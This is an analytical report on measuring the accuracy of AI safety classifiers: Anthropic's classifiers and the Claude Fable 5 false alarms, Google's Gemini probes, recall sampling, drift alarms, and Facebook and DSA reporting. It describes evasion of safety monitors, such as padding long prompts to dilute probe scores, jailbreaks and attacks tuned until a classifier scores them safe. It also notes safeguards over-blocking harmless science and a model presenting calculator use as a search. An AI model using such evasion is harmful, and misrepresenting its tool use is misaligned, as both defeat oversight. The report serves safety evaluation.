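The researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds using WildChat and OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. They allowed the system to flag up to 5% of single-message WildChat prompts, and to increase refusals by up to 5 points on OR-Bench and 0.5 points on longer WildChat conversations. These are upper limits rather than forecasts of the rate on traffic. The result of 0.38 points was below even the strictest limit.

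### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replace the pair of classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. In their final system, a probe on Claude's activations screens every exchange using almost no extra compute. It passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, and the final score combines the probe's score with that model's.

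They tested this system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without affecting what users saw. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues also report refusal rates on live traffic for three earlier systems. They set the thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, which allows a comparison between that test set and live traffic.

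| System | WildChat | Production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, as in 2025 | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | At most 0.1% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Not stated | 0.050% |

Although WildChat consists of real user prompts, its refusal rate was between 1.4 and almost 3 times the rate on Anthropic's traffic. Real prompts from one service are evidently an imperfect substitute for those from another. In this case the error was on the cautious side, because the test set overestimated how often users would be refused.

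The researchers compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but most of that difference did not come from the new design. In their own comparison, the old design with the new threshold and newly trained classifiers had a rate of 0.073%. The units also differ, because the 0.38% counts added refusals among conversations while the 0.05% counts flags among queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. The fairer comparison is between 0.073% and 0.050%, and two of the intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one. The final system's main advantage was that it used about an eighth as much compute as the most efficient earlier system.

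The main text gives no sample sizes for the traffic rates, so it is hard to tell whether small differences, such as 0.036% versus 0.038%, are due to chance.

Setting a threshold on general conversation also doesn't establish how often specialists' harmless requests will be flagged. With thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only briefly, but it could matter more to a scientist than the average refusal rate.

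### Google's probes on long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Most were trained only on short prompts, because training on long ones takes a lot of compute. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so a user can paste in a whole codebase and add one harmful request.

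The simplest probe gives each token a score and flags the prompt if the average is high enough. Suppose each token in a harmful request of 100 tokens scores +10, and the probe flags any average above 0. On its own, the request averages +10. If the user adds 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each, the average becomes

(100 × 10 − 900,000 × 1) / 900,100 ≈ −1

and the probe misses the request.

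An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it can still fail on long prompts because the rest of the prompt can outweigh the request. If a prompt has about 10,000 tokens of code for every token of the request, the request gets only about 5% of the total weight, even when each of its tokens has 500 times the weight of a code token.

A probe could instead use only the highest-scoring token. Harmless tokens then can't dilute a harmful request, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, the probe would flag 0.01% of harmless prompts with 100 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

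Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise for further study, a probe that takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. A short harmful passage can still produce a high score, but a single stray token has less influence. The table shows how this probe and some of the others performed.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
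|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring token | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

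Both probes were trained only on short prompts, but the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and the selected probe missed 3%. The researchers write that the attention probe flags too much on long prompts, but in their results it flags too little. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked as well as the new design, but increased the cost of training 22-fold. A second version of the highest-scoring-token probe, with more components, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

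The percentages for long attacks are consistent with a total of 231 prompts, of which the selected probe missed seven. That gives a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 6% for its miss rate, or wider if some of the prompts contain the same harmful request in different positions. The improvement over the attention probe is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the better probes could be.

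The harmless prompts resemble real traffic more than the attacks do. The short ones include coding requests from real users of a Google product. The training data came from a different product, so the test also measures how well a probe transfers between products. The long ones also start from users' coding requests, but the researchers padded them with public code to nearly the maximum length, so they probably vary less than real long prompts.

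The selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions that experts had chosen because they resembled attacks, about ten times its rate on short coding prompts. Recall varied even more between kinds of attack. The probe missed 2% of requests with well-known jailbreaks added, 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, and 42% of requests that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. Its recall on real attacks would depend on how often each kind occurs, which the test sets do not show.

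Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes Google deployed, but these error rates are not those of the system that protects Gemini's users, and they give no refusal rate for the deployed version. A false positive rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 wrong flags per million harmless requests, so Google may well use a stricter threshold or a further check. The researchers recommend a further check in which a language model judges only the prompts for which the probe's score is inconclusive. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

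### False alarms after the launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, among other subjects. When a classifier is triggered, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. In the launch post, Anthropic described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal" and warned that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

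Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would involve a fallback, according to *Claude Fable 5*, an Italian news report from IlSoftware.it. Complaints began within hours. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that ordinary cancer terminology had set off the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

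The stated rate could be right despite the complaints, which IlSoftware.it presents as a sign that it was wrong. Even a small share of sessions on a popular service involves many people, and the people who complain are not a random sample of users. The average also doesn't show which users the false alarms affect. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist could have met a fallback in nearly every session while most other users never saw one.

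A rate per session can't be compared directly with the rates per query in the 2026 classifier paper either. If a classifier flags one request in a thousand at random, about 5% of sessions with 50 requests will include a flag. The stated rate could therefore mean a low rate per request, or a high one if most sessions are short.

Anthropic chose the broad block because misuse of biology could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The classifier also had a safety margin, so it blocked some content that Anthropic considered very likely harmless. Those blocks are false positives if the classifier is judged by whether the requests were harmful, but not if it is judged by whether it followed its rules.

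In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them. The company says it checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate. The 85% drop alone does not show whether the classifier got better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests or just flags fewer of both.

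A cybersecurity update followed in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average. Part of the reduction came from a new rule allowing people to use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Blocking those requests had been correct under the old rules, so allowing them reduces interventions without making the classifier more accurate. The announcement also describes the figure as 60% fewer false positives, which is not the same as 60% fewer interventions.

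The description of the 85% fall for biology also changed. In August it referred to all biology fallbacks, but in September it referred to flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions could both be correct only if nearly all the earlier fallbacks came from such questions, or if fallbacks on research questions also fell by about 85%.

The false alarms had a commercial cost. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, whose users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Such complaints give a developer a strong reason to find and fix false positives. Missed misuse doesn't produce them, because someone who gets dangerous help from a model has no reason to report it.

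### Missed misuse

A refusal rate on traffic says a lot about false alarms and almost nothing about misses. With π, R and F for prevalence, recall and false positive rate as before,

refusal rate = πR + (1 − π)F

so F can be at most the refusal rate divided by (1 − π). If harmful requests are rare, this is almost the same as the refusal rate. R could be anything, because the term πR is tiny whether the classifier catches all the misuse or none of it.

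Suppose a classifier refuses 500 out of a million requests, a rate of 0.05%, and ten of the million are harmful. The false positive rate is almost the same whether the classifier caught all ten (490 false alarms, or 0.049%) or none of them (500 false alarms, or 0.050%), but recall is 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

Neither company reports recall on organic misuse in these papers or in the announcements about Fable. In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI came closer by measuring average precision on labelled production text, but their categories covered more common harms, such as sexual content and harassment.

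The recall figures that Anthropic and Google publish come from curated attacks. Anthropic's 2025 system for blocking chemical weapons misuse refused more than 95% of 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from its training data, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. But these attempts were all variations on ten questions, and the researchers also used jailbreak attempts to set the thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues tested the 2026 probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whom Anthropic had paid to attack its systems. The best version let about 1.4% of these attacks succeed.

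The paid attackers differ from real ones in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They worked on set questions and had a financial incentive to find weaknesses, so they may have been more skilled and persistent than most people who want something harmful. But a real attacker can choose a question that nobody at Anthropic thought to include, or ask only for the one missing step in a plan, a request that might look like ordinary research.

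*Clio* (2024), an earlier Anthropic paper, comes closest to an independent check of the company's classifiers on real conversations. It covers the general classifiers that enforced Anthropic's usage policy before the constitutional classifiers existed. Clio is a system that groups conversations by topic. The researchers ran it on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The random sample included conversations that the classifiers had not flagged, which avoids the verification bias of checking only flagged conversations.

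The average concern score of a cluster and the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged had a correlation of 0.71. The researchers then looked at clusters where the two disagreed and found several kinds of harmless conversation that the classifiers often flagged:

- requests for help with résumés and job applications, perhaps because they contain personal details, as attempts to track someone do
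- programming questions related to security or networks
- combat statistics for creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons
- advice on choosing profile pictures

The classifiers also probably missed some violations. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's policy prohibited such translations. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

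Those percentages do not measure recall, because some conversations in each cluster may have been within the rules. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares cluster averages. Suppose 30 of the 100 conversations in a cluster are harmful and the classifier flags 30 harmless ones instead. Its recall is zero, even though the share it flags equals the share that is harmful.

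A model produced the concern scores, which *Clio* treats as correct for this comparison. *Clio* reports that the scoring was highly reliable, but the model and the classifiers could still overlook the same disguised requests. When a classifier missed a request, the user still may not have got what they asked for, because Claude might have refused or another classifier might have blocked it.

This method works best for common kinds of misuse. Clio finds patterns across many conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, which is the kind of case the constitutional classifiers are meant to stop.

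## Measuring accuracy on deployed traffic

A developer has to label some deployed traffic to measure a classifier's accuracy on it. Labeling a random sample of flagged requests is enough to estimate precision. Estimating recall also requires labels on unflagged requests, which are far more numerous and almost all harmless.

### Recall from a random sample

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000,000 requests and flags 4,000 of them. Reviewers label 400 of the flags, chosen at random, and find that 80 are harmful. Precision is about 20%, so about 800 of the 4,000 flags are correct. The reviewers also label 2,000 of the 996,000 unflagged requests and find one harmful request. Each of these labels represents 498 requests, so the classifier missed about 498 harmful ones, and its recall is

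800 / (800 + 498) ≈ 62%

The precision estimate is fairly good, with a 95% interval from 16% to 24%. The recall estimate is poor because it depends on the one missed request that reviewers found. The 95% interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.57, which corresponds to between 13 and 2,775 missed requests. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 98%, even if the count of 800 correct flags is exactly right. If the classifier did miss 498 requests, reviewers who repeated the exercise would have a 37% chance of finding none and reporting a recall of 100%.

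More labels narrow the interval for recall, but slowly. If reviewers labeled 40,000 unflagged requests and found 20 harmful ones, the interval would be 51% to 72%. At a minute per request, the labeling would take about 670 hours. If the classifier missed only ten harmful requests in a million, as might happen with weapons misuse, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged requests to expect to find one.

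### Labelling near the threshold

Reviewers can find more of the missed requests by looking where they are most likely to be. Most classifiers give a score, and a harmful request that escapes a flag often scores just below the threshold. The developer can divide the unflagged requests into bands by score, label some bands more heavily than others, and weight the results:

recall = T / (T + N₁m₁/n₁ + N₂m₂/n₂ + …)

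Here T is the number of correct flags, N₁ is the number of unflagged requests in the first band, n₁ is how many of them reviewers labelled, and m₁ is how many of those were harmful.

In the example, suppose the developer had set aside the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests as a separate band before labelling began. About 40 of the reviewers' 2,000 labels were in this band, including the one harmful request they found. The reviewers now label another 1,000 requests from the band and find 20 harmful ones. The table uses these new labels for the band and the original labels for everything else.

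| Unflagged requests | Number | Labelled | Harmful | Each label represents | Estimated misses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 244 to 618 |
| All others | 976,000 | 1,960 | 0 | 498 | 0 | 0 to 1,837 |

Estimated recall is now 800 out of 1,200, or 67%. Adding the ends of the two intervals, which slightly overstates the uncertainty, gives a range of 25% to 77%, compared with 22% to 98% before. Without the weights, 20 harmful requests among 2,960 labels would imply about 6,700 misses and a recall of 11%.

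Nearly all the improvement is at the top of the range. The bottom hardly changes because it depends on the other 976,000 requests, where even a very low rate of harm would mean many misses. To raise the bottom to 50%, reviewers would have to label about 20,000 of those requests and find none harmful.

Labelling more requests near the threshold can't uncover harmful requests that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, and there may be many of these. In the 2026 relabelling of the *HateDay* tweets, about half of the hateful tweets were outside the top 3.2% of scores.

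A second classifier with different weaknesses could help reviewers find such requests. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on 49 prompts that an automated attack had altered until a DeBERTa classifier scored them as safe. The language model gpt-4o-mini flagged 84% of them, and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. If it flagged 0.7% of the 996,000 unflagged requests, a team would have about 7,000 that it could sample heavily. But the attack had targeted only DeBERTa, and a request that a person has disguised well might get past both models.

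### Reweighting a curated set

A developer who can't label much traffic may be able to reweight a curated set so that its mix of requests matches traffic. Each kind of harmful request gets the weight

wₖ = (share of kind k in traffic) / (share of kind k in the curated set)

and recall is the weighted number of flagged harmful requests divided by the weighted number of all harmful requests.

In the invented example that opened this subject, the curated set had 900 explicit and 100 veiled harmful requests, while 40% of the harmful requests in traffic were explicit and 60% veiled. The weights are 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 and 0.6/0.1 = 6. The classifier flagged 882 of the explicit requests and 60 of the veiled ones, so weighted recall is

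(0.44 × 882 + 6 × 60) / (0.44 × 900 + 6 × 100) ≈ 75%

which is the true figure on traffic, although the raw recall on the curated set was 94%. The price is a less precise estimate. Most of the weight falls on 100 veiled requests, and the uncertainty about those alone gives a range of 69% to 81%.

Reweighting fails for any kind of request that the curated set lacks, because the formula then divides by zero. Suppose a fifth of the harmful requests in traffic spread their purpose over several innocent-looking messages, and the curated set contains none of these. Even if the 75% recall estimate is right for the rest, overall recall could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Reweighting also requires the developer to know the mix of harmful requests in traffic, and learning it requires finding some of the requests that the classifier misses.

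Developers can avoid naming the kinds of text by training a model to tell curated text from traffic. If the model assigns a curated example three times the average probability of having come from traffic, that example gets three times the average weight. Leong used such weights to adjust four safety classifiers to new prompts. For three of them, the model separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so every old prompt got the lowest weight allowed. Because these weights were equal, the result was the same as no reweighting, but the software raised no error.

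One cause was that the model had hundreds or thousands of numbers describing each text but only a few hundred texts. For one classifier, Leong split a single set of prompts in half at random, and the model still learned to tell the halves apart with 94% accuracy on its training data, though it did no better than chance on other prompts. Compressing each text to 32 numbers prevented the failure on a set of jailbreaks. The goal was for the classifier's answer, which could be "harmful", "harmless" or both, to include the true label 90% of the time. For Llama Guard 3, this share rose from 56% to 89%. Leong did not measure how often the answer was "both", so the share may have risen only because the classifier gave that answer more often. The test was also close to the case where reweighting can't work, since every old prompt was harmless and every new one counted as harmful.

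### Silent trial runs

Before letting a classifier block requests, a developer can run it silently on live traffic, recording its scores without acting on them. Anthropic did this for a month with its 2026 system. A silent run uses real requests and the production software, and false alarms don't affect users. It also lets reviewers see how a conversation continues after a request that the classifier would have blocked.

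A silent run is especially useful for comparing two classifiers. Both process the same requests, including the same number of harmful ones, so the ratio of their recalls equals the ratio of their correct flags. Reviewers can calculate this ratio by labelling only the flagged requests. If the old classifier has 800 correct flags and the new one has 1,000, the new one's recall is 25% higher in relative terms, however many harmful requests both missed.

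But a silent run cannot show how people will react once the classifier starts to block them. Some will rephrase their requests until one gets through, which will lower the classifier's recall. Traffic also changes for other reasons, so a developer needs a way to notice when an old measurement no longer applies.

Leong tested an alarm that needs no labels. It compares the distribution of a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with that of an earlier batch, and goes off if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold. Each of 800 simulated runs had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new type, such as jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. In 87% of runs, the alarm detected the change without a false alarm, after an average of 40 new prompts with the 100-score window. In the other 13%, it went off before the change or on a comparison stream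 with no change.

A switch from harmless to mostly harmful prompts is much more drastic than any change a large service is likely to face. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, the alarm detected the new type reliably only once it made up about 20% of the stream. The alarm would almost certainly not go off if misuse doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic.

The alarm detects changes in scores, which may be unrelated to accuracy. When Leong tested it on a mixture of harmless prompts that included code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the same kind of mixture lowered it to 2.6%. The alarm can also miss a loss of accuracy, which is more serious. On 22 harmful prompts that an attack had altered to get safe scores from DeBERTa, the alarm on DeBERTa's scores failed to go off in 38 of 40 runs, because the attack made the scores look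 like those of ordinary traffic.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside a company can't label its traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), OpenAI studied whether they could use public conversations instead. The study measured how often OpenAI's models misbehave, not a classifier's accuracy, but both estimates depend on whether the sample resembles deployed traffic.

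Sheahan and Carroll randomly sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They had each of five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to every conversation. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the five, then checked the replies for 19 kinds of problem, including hateful content, made-up facts and lying about tool use. Sheahan and Carroll compared the results with rates from at least about 200,000 production conversations per model.

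The rates predicted from WildChat were typically wrong by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Their correlation with production rates was 0.65, across problems whose frequencies spanned four orders of magnitude. WildChat is therefore good enough for telling common problems from very rare ones, but if the predicted rate is 0.1%, the production rate could be 0.01% or 1%. The refusal rates of Anthropic's classifiers matched more closely, with those on WildChat within a factor of three of those on Anthropic's own traffic.

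The predictions were worst for six problems related to agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. The raw errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others, though raw ratios can become very large when a problem is rare. WildChat has little agentic work, and reweighting its conversations could not supply what is missing. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

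A longer paper from the same project, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), found that OpenAI's recent private traffic gave more accurate predictions than WildChat. Over three models, the average error factor was 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's traffic and 2.44 for those from WildChat. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

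Testing on the right conversations did not guarantee an accurate forecast. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was a factor of 21, in the forecast of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test and production software, a source of error that a silent trial run avoids.

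### Privacy and model labellers

A company's access to its own traffic is also limited. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, API requests, and conversations with file attachments. People who plan to misuse a model may well prefer some of these channels. Recall measured on the remaining traffic would then show how often the classifier catches the less careful misusers.

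Privacy is also a reason to label with a language model, since no employee then has to read the conversations. Model labels are cheap too, which matters when a recall estimate requires tens of thousands of them, but their errors can bias the estimate in either direction.

If the labelling model tends to miss the same harmful requests as the classifier, the estimated recall will be too high. Suppose a classifier catches 750 of 1,000 harmful requests. The labelling model recognises 90% of the ones it caught but only 40% of the ones it missed, perhaps because both models were trained on similar data. The labels then show 675 caught and 100 missed, which gives an estimated recall of 87% instead of 75%. If the labelling model had recognised 90% of both groups, the estimate would have been correct, because both counts would have shrunk by the same proportion.

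False alarms by the labelling model have the opposite effect, making recall look lower than it is. In the earlier example, with 996,000 unflagged requests and 498 real misses, a labelling model that marked one harmless request in a thousand as harmful would add nearly 1,000 false misses. Recall would appear to be about 35% instead of 62%. People therefore need to check most of the unflagged requests that the model marks as harmful, along with a random sample of those it marks as harmless.

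Agreement between two sets of model labels is weak evidence that either is right. In OpenAI's study, the same model graded both the WildChat replies and the production replies, so the match between the results is some evidence that the conversations are similar but very little evidence that the grades are correct. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies, and the order barely changed when they switched judges, but both judges were OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

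Labelling models can also fail without any visible error. Some write out hidden reasoning first, and a limit on output length can cut them off before they answer. Leong found that with a limit of 16 tokens, three such models gave no valid score for any of 100 prompts, and the scoring software filled in a default. One of them, OpenAI's o3, needed about 46 tokens to give a valid score half the time on harmless prompts, and 117 on harmful prompts with an attack string attached. At a limit between those two numbers, a harmful prompt with an attack string would be more likely than a harmless one to get no valid label. The prompts with attack strings were also longer, which may explain some of the difference.

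### Facebook's proactive rate

Companies often publish figures that leave out missed items. For years, Facebook reported a "proactive rate" for hate speech, the share of the hate speech it removed that its systems had found before any user reported it. The rate rose from 23.6% when Facebook began publishing it to over 97% by October 2021, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021).

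The rate leaves out hate speech that Facebook never removed, so it does not measure recall. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, an abridged Wall Street Journal report, describes internal documents with much lower figures. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3% to 5%, and at 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

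Both sets of figures can be true. If users post 1,000 hateful messages, and Facebook removes 40 that its systems found and one that a user reported, the proactive rate is 98% even though 96% of the hate speech is still there. The rate can also rise without any improvement in detection if Facebook removes fewer of the messages that users report. If it had removed ten reported messages instead of one, the rate would have been 80%. The documents suggest that something like this happened. Facebook had cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech, which made its technology look more successful.

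The internal estimates also don't exactly measure recall, because they count views instead of posts. It is unclear from the news report how the employees counted the views of a removed post. If they counted only views before removal, posts that the systems removed quickly would count little toward the estimates.

Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, agreed that the proactive rate does not show what the company misses. He argued that prevalence is the better measure. Hate speech made up about 0.05% of content views, down by almost half from three quarters earlier. He also objected to judging the technology by removals alone, because Facebook shows suspect posts to fewer people when it is not confident enough to delete them.

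Prevalence does include what the systems missed, and it may matter more to users than recall. But it also depends on how much hate speech people post, which weakens it as a measure of a classifier. A prevalence of 0.05% could mean that Facebook prevents most views of hate speech, or that people posted little of it. Rosen did not give a competing estimate of the share that the systems removed.

### Accuracy reports under the Digital Services Act

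Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires many online services to publish transparency reports that describe any automated moderation, its precise purposes and any safeguards. The reports must also include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of that moderation. The Act exempts micro and small enterprises from this requirement unless they run a very large platform (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*).

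Early reports followed no common format. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced templates that services have had to use since July 2025. Very large platforms and search engines report every six months and other services once a year, within two months of the end of each reporting period. The first reports from very large platforms under the new format covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026.

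These reports give accuracy indicators in a machine-readable numerical section on automated moderation, and describe the automated tools in a separate text section. This makes it easier to put different platforms' figures side by side, but it doesn't make them comparable, because Article 15 does not specify precision or recall, or require platforms to say how they chose the items they checked. A platform that rechecks a sample of its automated removals and finds 5% of them mistaken has measured precision. It could truthfully report an error rate of 5% while its systems missed nearly all of the harmful content, as Facebook's appear to have done in 2021.
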